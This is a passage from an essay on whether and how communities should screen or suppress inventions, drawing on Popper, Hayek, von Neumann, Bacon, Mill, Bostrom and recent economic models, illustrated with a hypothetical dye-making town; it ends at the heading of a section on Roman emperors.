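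That gap is manageable, but Clancy estimates that the specialists put the yearly risk of human extinction at 140 times the superforecasters' figure. In one version of his model, if the specialists are right, faster science is a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than a century of present welfare. If the superforecasters are right, only someone who values the future far more highly would object. A board of supervisors could consult both groups, and its decision could still depend on which one it trusted.

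Collingridge himself still thought control was possible. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers cite his dilemma far more often than his remedies, which were mostly ways to limit the damage from mistakes. He wanted societies to prefer technologies that they can correct, to keep alternatives available, and to rely on many small units rather than a few huge ones. A town that keeps some of its old dye works open can abandon the new blue without going bankrupt. However, it pays more for cloth every year, and gets nothing in return if the new dye is harmless.

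### What nobody knows yet and what no office can collect

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave a more general reason to doubt foresight in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacks theories that claim to predict the course of history. According to an article in Mises Wire, he argued that the growth of knowledge influences history and that nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict history. In a line quoted on the blog naimisha_forest, he wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". His reason was that a person who could predict the content of a future discovery would already have made it.

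Supervisors have trouble foreseeing what an invention will do because its effects depend partly on later inventions. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. The military censors, whose job was to spot military uses, had his whole work in front of them but saw no reason to keep it secret, so he published it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

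Still, a person can predict something useful about an invention without knowing how to make it. Emanuel Swedenborg correctly observed in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need an engine with enough force for its weight, nearly two centuries before anyone had such an engine. Popper also allowed predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. One such prediction is that poisoning will become easier if anyone can make the residue for pennies, and a supervisor worried about the well needs to know little more than that.

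In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of what an economic planner needs to know is already known, but is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows which boats are sailing half empty. Nobody can collect all this knowledge in one office, because there is too much of it, it changes daily, and people often could not write it down if asked. Prices let people act on it without anyone having to collect it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin use less of it without needing to know why.

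A board that screens inventions has the same problem. Its members may understand the chemistry of the blue dye, but they will not know that a sailmaker wants it because dyed canvas rots more slowly, or that a widow could live on the income from one small vat, so they will tend to underestimate what the town loses by refusing it. Hayek's argument applies less to judging harms, because the price of blue cloth reflects what the sailmaker knows but not the illness of people downstream who neither buy nor sell it. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a state can forbid certain poisonous substances without damaging competition.

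The effects of some inventions are also much easier to foresee than those of others. Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the danger comes from an invention's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than an ordinary one before anyone built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. By contrast, Hiram Maxim made the kind of mistake Thamus expected from inventors when he said that his machine gun would make war impossible.

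People sometimes foresee a harm and do nothing about it. In 1925, two years after leaded petrol went on sale, American physicians warned that it would poison the public. The United States did not finish removing lead from road fuel until 1996. Collingridge's dilemma does not quite fit this case, because the knowledge came early and the government still let the industry grow.

All this supports the claim that a community can judge inventions best when the danger is destruction. The classical thinkers, as Strauss reads them, cared at least as much about character. But nobody can tell from the chemistry of a dye whether cheap blue cloth will make young people vain. Even after an invention is in use, people disagree about whether its effects are good, as they do about encryption and the internet.

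### Lions and lambs

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the atomic bomb, doubted that a society could separate good inventions from bad ones even if it could tell which were which. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), written while he served on the US Atomic Energy Commission, he argued that dangerous techniques are themselves useful or lie very close to useful ones, which makes it impossible to "separate the lions from the lambs". Governments had worked hard to keep military science apart from open science, but he thought such secrecy lasted perhaps five years. He thought a division of any field into useful and harmful subjects would probably break down within ten.

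He added that a ban on harmful techniques would have to last, whereas a military secret can be worth keeping even for a few years. The ban would also have to cover the whole world, because the techniques would have military uses and whoever broke it would gain an advantage. But an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their quarrels. He also thought the industrial age was too attached to invention to accept such restraint unless the disasters it feared had already happened.

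Clancy replies that a delay of several years can be quite valuable even if von Neumann was right. Von Neumann accepts that the separation can last that long, and Clancy thinks advanced AI might soon change what societies can do about biological weapons. If better defences are five years away, a five-year delay may be enough for a city.

Von Neumann probably also underestimated how long some useful technologies can be kept separate from harmful ones. About thirty countries now run nuclear reactors and nine have nuclear weapons, although the two technologies share much of their physics and some of their equipment. He seems closer to the truth about whole fields of knowledge, where the useful and the harmful are harder to separate. The dyer's town cannot study chemistry without learning about poisons, but it may be able to sell blue cloth for a long time without selling the residue.

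Von Neumann warned that most early guesses about a technology's effects are wrong, and one of his own is an example. He expected that people would learn to control the global climate and then use that power in ways even worse than nuclear war. According to Sandberg, militarily useful weather modification still does not exist. Von Neumann concluded that the only safety lay in a long series of small, correct decisions, which would take patience, flexibility and intelligence. That rules out suppressing whole sciences. But a city that makes many small decisions about particular inventions, and corrects them as it learns, is already supervising inventions to some extent.

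### Whether somebody else would have invented it

Even a city that foresaw an invention's effects perfectly might achieve nothing by refusing it, because others may make it anyway. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. The Technium repeats some of their cases, including that four men in four countries discovered sunspots in 1611 and that four people separately formulated the law of the conservation of energy in 1847. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once the necessary conditions exist, and that it does not depend on any one inventor. They also thought nobody could know of an invention in advance, so if they were right, a supervisor could neither predict it nor prevent it.

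Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant technology was invented at nearly the same time by two or more teams working independently. The exceptions, he says, often come from accidents or experimental errors. Kelly (2010) considers the possibility that if history were rerun, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. The sociologist Robert Merton made a more qualified claim in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the required knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem.

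Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of discoveries made independently by more than one person cannot show how common they are, because estimating the rate also requires counting the discoveries that only one person made. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects, and so doubles this to about 2.5 per cent per project. Structural biologists keep unusually good records of unpublished work, and in their field 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes over who invented something first affected only about 1 in 5,000 American patent applications.

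These figures suggest that an abandoned idea can stay undiscovered for a long time. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. Research communities that stop communicating also come to study different subjects. After the First World War began, scientists cited far fewer papers from the other side, and the two sides' research subjects grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for twenty years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had already studied in depth.

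But important ideas attract more people. In structural biology, the protein that drew the most interest had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within twenty years falls to about 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that people would rediscover the main ideas in science and technology if they were lost, but that many minor ones would stay lost.

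This is a problem for anyone who wants to suppress inventions. A supervisor can recognise a dangerous invention in advance mainly when its importance is obvious, and then rival inventors can see it too. Suppression would work best on an idea that nobody else thinks worth pursuing, but the supervisor is unlikely to notice such an idea either. Accidental discoveries are a partial exception. The dyer found a cheap poison while looking for a colour, and if the town hears of it before anyone else, keeping the recipe secret might delay its spread by decades.

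### Five groups and one invention

Over a long enough period, even unlikely discoveries may happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, which Sandberg quotes, holds that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Charles Babbage, for example, conceived a mechanical calculating engine in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Bostrom does not claim that people will build every possible machine, which would be impossible with finite resources. Because he sets no date, the conjecture is hard to test, since a capability that nobody has obtained may still arrive later. A city that accepts the conjecture could still care a great deal whether a weapon arrives in ten years or in five hundred.

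How long suppression delays an invention depends on how many groups are working on it. Suppose that five cities each have a group working on the same siege engine, and each group has a 10 per cent chance of success each year, whatever the others do. The chance that all five fail in a given year is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent. The average wait for the first success is therefore 1/0.41, or 2.4 years.

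| Groups still working | Chance that somebody succeeds in a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 years |
| 4 | 34% | 2.9 years |
| 3 | 27% | 3.7 years |
| 2 | 19% | 5.3 years |
| 1 | 10% | 10 years |

A city that stops its own group while the others carry on delays the invention by about six months. If three other cities have already stopped, the same decision adds nearly five years. Each city therefore has good reason to make stopping conditional on the others doing the same. A joint agreement is also fragile, because if one of four stopped groups starts again, the average wait falls from 10 years to 5.3.

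The example slightly overstates how well suppression works because it assumes the task never gets easier. If progress in other fields doubles the remaining group's chance of success every five years, the average wait is about six and a half years instead of ten. Stopping one group would delay the invention even less if its engineers moved to another city.

The cities might not even agree about whether to stop. Suppose each city honestly judges whether an invention would do more harm than good, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful one. If five cities decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 23 per cent, and with fifty cities it is 92 per cent. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse, and he thinks the remedy is for people to share what they know before anyone acts. If one group can release a dangerous invention on everyone, supervision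 by separate cities may fail even if every supervisor is well-meaning and usually right.

### What a delay is worth

Delaying an invention can be worthwhile even if it comes in the end, though people who call suppression futile often assume otherwise. If the siege engine were a weapon with a one in a thousand chance each year of destroying civilisation, lengthening the average wait from 2.4 years to 10 would avoid a risk of about 1 in 130, even if nobody used the extra time for anything. If only one city stopped, the risk avoided would be about 1 in 2,000.

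Delaying a technology can be worth much more if something useful arrives first. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after long sea voyages began. He thinks vaccines invented earlier could have prevented the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas. Some inventions, such as semaphore towers, also appear long after they become possible, so the order of inventions is partly accidental. Differential technology development, the strategy of delaying dangerous technologies and bringing protective ones forward, relies on this.

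Delaying research also delays its benefits. Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does roughly seventy times as much good as a dollar given to a person earning $50,000 a year. A city that slowed all research for fear of one weapon would lose many medicines. Clancy also presents an argument for speed from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. If people spend more on safety as they grow richer, faster growth may shorten the period in which they can destroy themselves but cannot yet afford good protection. This argument depends on protection improving faster than danger grows.

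### Speed limits

A city can learn what an invention does by waiting or by trying it on a small scale. The MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how a regulator should combine the two. In their model, a developer chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period. The technology is either good for society, so that more of it is better, or bad, so that more of it is worse, and nobody knows at the start which it is. The developer learns both by increasing the scale and by letting time pass. Some side effects may show up only when the scale is large and enough time has passed.

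Because the scale can never be reduced, society has to live with the result if the developer has scaled up too far when bad news arrives. Holding back therefore keeps open the choice of stopping later. The developer gains when society gains and loses when it loses, but he gives more weight to the gains than society does, perhaps because he keeps much of the profit while other people bear most of the harm.

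Suppose the dyer's town has room for ten vats, which cannot be removed once built and will run until the end of the second year. Each vat gains the town 1 per year if the process is safe and loses it 2 per year if not, and the two are equally likely. The only way to find out is to run at least one vat for a year. Building all ten at once gives the town an expected loss of 10. A single trial vat has an expected loss of 1, but half the time the town learns that it can safely build nine more, which are worth 9 in the second year. The trial therefore has an expected gain of 3.5. Suppose also that the dyer gets twice the town's gain and bears a quarter of its loss. He expects 15 from building all ten at once and 10.5 from the trial, so he will build all ten at once unless somebody stops him.

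Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the scale that the developer may reach in each period, with no penalty at or below the cap and an infinite penalty above it. The cap never falls, and it depends only on what the regulator has learned so far. She sets it at the scale she would choose if she ran the technology herself with her own information. In the dyer's town, the cap is one vat in the first year. It rises to ten in the second year if the trial goes well and otherwise stays at one.

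The first of the paper's two theorems shows that this policy gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer knows privately and however strongly he favours gains over losses. If he knows nothing that the regulator does not, no policy can do better than her own choice. If he knows more, he may decide to stay below the cap. Since he is less cautious than society, anything that makes him hold back would give society reason to hold back too. For example, a dyer who secretly learns that the process is poisonous will not build even the trial vat, which benefits the town. The policy does not give the best result in every case, because a dyer who secretly learns that the process is safe must still wait a year, and the town loses by the delay.

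Their second theorem shows that, if there are only finitely many possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives this guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to abandon later. Any other policy with the same guarantee needs the same hard cap and must not penalise a developer for reaching it. Some of these policies reward him for moving towards the cap, but once he has started, the regulator would do better to withdraw the reward so that he is more willing to stop early.

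Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to cases where people can make a bad technology good by working on its dangers. Waiting then gives people time to repair the technology as well as to learn about it, and both theorems still hold. A cap partly answers von Neumann, since the regulator who sets it does not have to separate useful techniques from harmful ones in advance. It also eases the Collingridge dilemma, because she lets a technology grow only as fast as she learns about it.

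The model leaves out several of the hardest parts of the problem. It assumes that the developer shares society's view of which outcomes are good, so it does not cover a poisoner who wants the residue because it kills, or a town that cannot agree whether respect for magistrates is worth preserving. It also assumes that the regulator can see the scale of the technology and enforce a penalty that nobody would risk. The regulator limits how widely people make or use an invention, but such limits do little about a published recipe.

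Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. This is a fair example of learning by doing, but a good outcome does not by itself show that the risk was worth taking. Similarly, a safe trial does not show that the dyer should have built all ten vats at once.

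Koh and Sanguanmoo also model one regulator and one developer, with no rival states. If four other cities are building vats as fast as they can, a cap in one city slows the spread of the process only slightly. That city might benefit from watching its neighbours make mistakes, as long as the harm stays there. If the poison flows downriver, the city suffers anyway, and its caution has mostly left it with less cloth. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the caps should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

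## Who should decide, and with what powers

The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can see how far a technology has spread, wants what society wants, and can enforce any cap she sets. In practice, anyone who judges inventions lacks at least one of these advantages. Strauss gave the task of judging inventions to the wise, but a city could also leave it to the inventors, an office of experts, or the citizens.

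| Judge | Knows most about | May lean towards | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise rulers | What is good for the city | Keeping their own position | Nobody, short of a revolt |
| Inventors | How the invention works | Their own work and income | Rival inventors, sometimes |
| Expert agency | Dangers of a familiar kind | Refusing too much, or pleasing the trade it inspects | Courts and legislators |
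| Citizens | How the invention affects daily life | The majority's tastes | The citizens themselves, at a later vote |

### Rulers, agencies and citizens

If wise and good people held office, their decisions would be hard to improve on, but finding such people is difficult. Citizens who cannot judge inventions will probably also struggle to tell who can, and anyone who wants power has a reason to seem wise. Plato chose the members of his dawn council partly by their awards for merit, but a city gives awards to people it already admires.

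Modern states usually turn to an agency, as they do for medicines, and some American legislators want one to license advanced AI. An agency's staff can test samples and keep records of past mistakes, which an assembly has no time for. But officials have more to fear from approving a harmful invention than from refusing a harmless one. If an official approves the blue dye and forty people die, the whole town will know she approved it. If she refuses a dye that would have been harmless, the households that would have gained from it never find out. She will therefore tend to refuse too much, though she may approve too much if the dyers can offer her a good job later.

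In the third book of the *Politics*, Aristotle gives a reason to trust citizens' judgment. He says the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and a guest judges a dinner better than the cook. Like Plato's Thamus, he doubts that makers are the best judges of their work, but he would have users judge it instead of a king. He also thinks that many ordinary people together might judge better than a few excellent ones.

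Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. If each of 101 citizens independently has a 55 per cent chance of being right about an invention, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 16 per cent if each has a 45 per cent chance. People who meet at a well every day probably do better than chance at judging what piped water would do to their village. They may do worse on a poison that none of them has seen, especially if they have all heard the same rumour about it.

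### The secrets of Salomon's House

In Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627), the inventors decide which inventions to develop. They belong to Salomon's House, a college of scientists on the island of Bensalem, whose thirty-six fellows are divided among nine offices. Twelve fellows sail abroad under the names of other nations and bring back books and patterns of experiments. The rest collect experiments from books and workshops, try new ones, tabulate the results, look for uses and work out general principles. None of the offices is responsible for considering how an invention would affect the island.

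The fellows raise that question only after they have made a discovery, when they meet to decide which discoveries to publish. They all swear to keep the rest secret, though they reveal some of these "sometimes to the State, and some not".

The fellows have much to conceal. They have built guns more powerful than any in Europe, boats that travel under water and fires that burn in water, and they test poisons on animals. They also make silks and "excellent dyes", and keep shops for goods that are not in common use on the island. When they decide to release an invention, they announce it on a tour of the main cities, where they also forecast plagues and storms. Anyone who invents something valuable receives a statue and a generous reward. The fellows already have statues of the monk who invented gunpowder and of the inventor of letters, an invention that Thamus criticised.

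This arrangement partly answers Thamus's objection, because the whole college decides and no inventor judges his own work alone. But thirty-six people who have spent their lives on discoveries may share the fondness Thamus complained of. Bacon guards against exaggeration by imposing disgrace and a fine on any fellow who makes a natural effect look more marvellous than it is. He gives no test for when a discovery is too dangerous to publish, however, and no rule for settling disagreements.

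Bacon also does not explain why the college may keep secrets from the state. Perhaps he thought that fellows who told the king everything would also be giving dangerous inventions to whoever inherited the throne. But if they keep secrets, the king cannot tell whether they are hiding a poison to protect his subjects or to rule them. William Rawley, who published the book, wrote in its preface that Bacon had also meant to set out the laws of the best commonwealth, but had preferred to collect natural history. Those laws might have defined the college's duties to the state.

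### A discovery withheld in 2026

Two American AI companies recently faced a similar decision. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said that newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses, and urged everyone to adopt them faster. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they restricted access to the findings.

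Unlike Bacon's fellows, the companies informed the state, but their statement mentions telling only one government, although people in every country depend on cryptography. The companies said they test their models for such abilities partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Publishing the methods would presumably have given defenders less time. The secrecy may not last, since, as the companies pointed out, laboratories outside America are also doing research. Both companies plan to finish replacing the old cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Once most other people have done the same, there will be much less reason to keep the methods secret.

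Anthropic had been more open in July, when the findings were less dangerous. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Outsiders cannot check the December findings this way, so they cannot judge whether the companies are withholding too much or too little. Secrecy may also have added to the alarm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

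The companies' motives were mixed. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too risky. Handling a dangerous discovery responsibly helps with both. Even so, publishing a working attack before banks and hospitals could protect themselves would have been reckless, and an independent agency would probably have withheld it too. But an agency could not have acted until the companies told it about the attack.

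### Mill's register of poisons

John Stuart Mill would have objected to giving any of these judges a general power to refuse inventions. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that people find out how to live by trying different ways of living. If some families in the dyer's town buy blue cloth and others do not, the town will learn something about what blue cloth does to manners, which it would not learn if the magistrates banned the cloth. Mill also thought that people develop their judgement by making choices, so a government that always chose well for them would still harm them.

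In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill considers the sale of poisons, a problem close to that of the dyer's residue. He argues that a ban infringes the liberty of the buyer, not the seller. He accepts that a government may try to prevent crimes as well as punish them, but warns that prevention is "far more liable to be abused" than punishment, because somebody could use almost any freedom to commit a crime. He would allow a ban if people bought poison only for murder. Since poison has innocent uses, he would instead have the seller label it and record the buyer's name and address, the date, the quantity and the stated purpose. The record takes an honest buyer a few minutes and provides evidence if the buyer commits murder.

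Such a register works if the fear of punishment deters most poisoners and the others can kill only a few people each. It will not stop a man who is willing to die, and identifying him afterward would be too late if his jar of poison could kill the whole town.

Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute also wants to correct Aristotle with some liberalism. In *Tool or Tyrant*, he argues that free markets produced modern medicine and much leisure, both of which help people live well, and that Aristotle's legally enforced order of purposes cannot explain this. He fears a "soft despotism" that would leave people comfortable but passive, and thinks either AI or the attempt to govern it could cause this. If he is right, a supervisor who chose citizens' tools to protect their character might weaken it.

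### Rivals and nervous rulers

People who stand to lose from an invention have a strong motive to get it banned. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that they can seldom stop it in the market, where buyers prefer the cheaper product, so they turn to guilds, courts and legislatures. Suppose the cheap blue dye would cost each of the town's twenty old dyers 200 drachmas, or 4,000 in all, while each of the 1,000 households would gain ten, or 10,000 in all. An old dyer might spend 100 drachmas to get the dye banned, but few households would give up a day's work to protect a gain of ten. The magistrates will therefore hear mostly from the old dyers, who will talk about poison in the river and respect for office rather than their incomes.

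Sandberg considers this a common pattern. His examples are the dairy industry's campaign against margarine and bills in the US Congress, supported by the music or film industry, to outlaw the phonograph and the video recorder. The bills failed or ended in a tax on recording media that went to the industry, so a campaign for a ban can bring an industry money even if nothing is banned.

The old dyers may be right about the river, and a chemist with no stake in the answer can check by testing the residue on fish. But if the city is also allowed to refuse inventions to protect its citizens' character, incumbents can make an argument that is very hard to check.

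Rulers can have their own reasons for blocking an invention. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model a ruler who would gain economically from a new technology but fears that it will make him easier to replace. He has no need to block it if he is completely secure, and if he faces strong political competition, blocking it would help his rivals by holding back the economy. He is most likely to block it when competition is limited but his power is insecure. They use the model to explain why landed aristocracies in Russia and Austria-Hungary obstructed industry in the nineteenth century. They add that a foreign threat can make blocking less attractive. War may therefore force bad rulers, as well as Strauss's good city, to accept inventions they would rather refuse.

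### Tyranny with and without supervision

A legal power to suppress inventions could be useful to a tyrant, who could ban a cheap printing press and approve better prison locks. To enforce his bans, he would need inspectors who could enter workshops and open letters, and they would also see much that had nothing to do with inventions.

Strauss feared tyranny for nearly the opposite reason. In the passage Burns quotes, he says that uncontrolled technology could make tyranny universal and perpetual. Recent developments in surveillance support his view. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers to watch 16 million people, and any of them might have refused an order. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI has dramatically reduced the cost and labour of surveillance, and that the practice has spread beyond historically authoritarian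 states.

The fear of tyranny is therefore a reason both to supervise some inventions and to distrust the supervisor. It matters most for tools that help a government watch and coerce its citizens, because a government has little motive to refuse such tools. Montesquieu's princes, for example, had no reason to ban the bombs that strengthened them against their own subjects. If Strauss was right about the danger, someone must be able to deny these tools to the government. His good and wise city has no separate body to do this, presumably because he thought wise rulers would not need one.

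### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the strongest case for wide preventive powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

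To show what a black ball might be like, he imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He supposes that anyone could then have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. To persuade his colleagues not to publish, Szilard would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have speculated about the reason. Taking away everyone's glass and batteries would have been about as difficult as keeping the secret.

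Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no world body can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

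He distinguishes four ways in which an invention could do this:

- It makes mass destruction easy for individuals, like the bomb made from glass and a battery.
- It gives powerful states a strong incentive to destroy, for example by making a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker.
- It tempts millions of people to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as a much worse form of global warming might.
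- It has a hidden flaw that causes a catastrophe by accident, even though careful people thought it worth using.

Bostrom thinks that stopping all research is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours avoiding some dangerous lines of work. Deterrence is not enough against a bomb that is easy to make, because some people do not mind dying. If one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 such people. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still let 80 attacks through, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent would let through eight.

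Hence he considers constant surveillance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. But if the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000, or a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up innocent people in that proportion.

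Surveillance within states cannot prevent a war between them, and a single state that refused to watch its citizens could endanger everyone else. Bostrom therefore also considers a global authority that could compel states to cooperate. He thinks both the surveillance and the authority might have to exist before anyone invents a black-ball technology, because there may be only days to react. He admits that a system ready to be switched on would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and would be risky even if nobody intended to use it.

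His aim is narrower than the classical thinkers' aim as Strauss reads them. The policing he considers would suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and would not try to shape people's character. He says that he has given one reason for such powers without weighing the reasons against them. He suggests starting with limited steps, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

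### Bostrom's critics

Some critics think that faster invention would be safer. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that most dangerous technologies probably have an antidote, as cheap vaccines would be for engineered viruses, and that developing many technologies at once makes it more likely that the antidote arrives in time. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, each representing a technology, including a black ball for a dangerous one and another ball for its antidote. If people draw the balls one by one, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw five at a time, it does so 28 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that an antidote exists and works as soon as somebody invents it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences in this way, because some future technologies may be much easier to use as weapons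 than to defend against.

*Enlightenment Values* also points out that bans mainly affect people who obey them. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop companies that make reactor fuel, but it might not stop North Korea. States have committed many of the worst massacres, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world government with the powers Bostrom describes would first have to stay in office, and might come to treat its opponents as threats to humanity.

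The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that oppression also creates some of the people Bostrom fears. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* names this effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. This is plausible, but if Bostrom is right, the effect would have to be large to matter much. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to destroy civilization with a black ball, so Bostrom estimates that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Doubling it would presumably add about as much.

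Ćirković would rather have experts map possible technologies in advance, so that people could choose not to develop the catastrophic ones. Such a map would be incomplete if Popper is right that we can't predict future knowledge, but engineers can often work out what known physics would allow.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would speak for humanity. They think a global security elite could present its own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish threats, which are direct, from risks, which are conditions that might lead to harm later. A government can stop when it has dealt with a threat, but if it tries to remove every risk, it will always have more to control.

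Whether to build Bostrom's system in advance depends largely on the chance of an easy bomb and the chance that a tyrant would seize the system, both of which are unknown. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an easy bomb this century, and the system would prevent the resulting disaster nine times in ten. Building it would then lower the chance of devastation by 9 percentage points. If tyranny would be as bad as devastation, the system is worth building when the chance of a tyrant seizing it is 5 per cent, but not when it is 15 per cent. A perpetual tyranny might also be worse than a devastation from which the survivors could recover. Bostrom's limited steps are easier to defend, because a tyrant would gain little from a list of who had ordered which DNA.

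### Appeals, reasons, expiry dates and divided authority

Some of these objections concern how a supervisor uses power, and a city can partly meet them with rules. A right to appeal to people who did not make the original decision helps correct honest mistakes and needless restrictions of liberty. If Mill was right that a ban infringes the buyer's liberty, both buyers and inventors should be able to appeal. People downstream who think the magistrates approved the dye too easily should be able to appeal too.

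Publishing the reasons for a decision helps guard against capture. If the magistrates must say why they refused the dye and whose evidence they relied on, other people can notice that all the evidence came from the old dyers. But some reasons are dangerous to publish. In 1979, the American journalist Howard Morland published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite the government's attempt to stop him in court. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he argued that letting a few experts declare topics off limits protected the nuclear establishment. A city could state publicly what kind of harm it fears, show the details to a few judges sworn to secrecy, and set a date for releasing them.

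An expiry date makes the supervisor justify a ban again once people know more. It therefore suits inventions whose effects are uncertain, and it prevents a ban from surviving merely because an incumbent likes it. But a ban can still do harm after it ends. Sandberg reports that US secrecy orders on patents reduced later work on the inventions even after the government lifted the orders. An expiry date is also a poor rule for a ban on the recipe for an easily made bomb, because if the ban lapses through carelessness, nobody can make the recipe secret again.

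Divided authority is the main protection against tyranny. Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before a surveillance system can operate, and letting each official see only the information he needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI systems as the monitors and wiping their memories, so that officials would have less information to misuse.

A city could divide the power to refuse inventions in a similar way. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 inventions are dangerous. Each of three boards recognises 90% of dangerous inventions but also condemns 20% of harmless ones, and the boards err independently.

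| Rule for refusing an invention | Dangerous ones refused, out of 10 | Harmless ones refused, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One board decides | 9 | 198 |
| Two of the three boards must agree | 9.7 | 103 |
| All three boards must agree | 7.3 | 8 |

Requiring all three boards to agree to a ban saves nearly all the harmless inventions, and one captured board can no longer ban a rival's product. But it also lets through more than a quarter of the dangerous ones. The town can accept that if the worst outcome is vain young people in blue cloth, but not if it is a black ball. The town might therefore let any one board stop an invention for thirty days, and require all three to agree to a longer ban. Different people would have to appoint each board, because three boards that answer to the same ruler will tend to make the same mistakes.

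## What happened when communities suppressed or screened technologies

Arguments about whether a community can hold back an invention tend to rely on the same few old stories, most of which are poor evidence. Historians often cannot tell whether the events happened or what was prohibited, as with the ban on missiles in the Lelantine war. Living communities, modern statutes and the files of a patent office provide much better evidence.

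### Two Roman emperors

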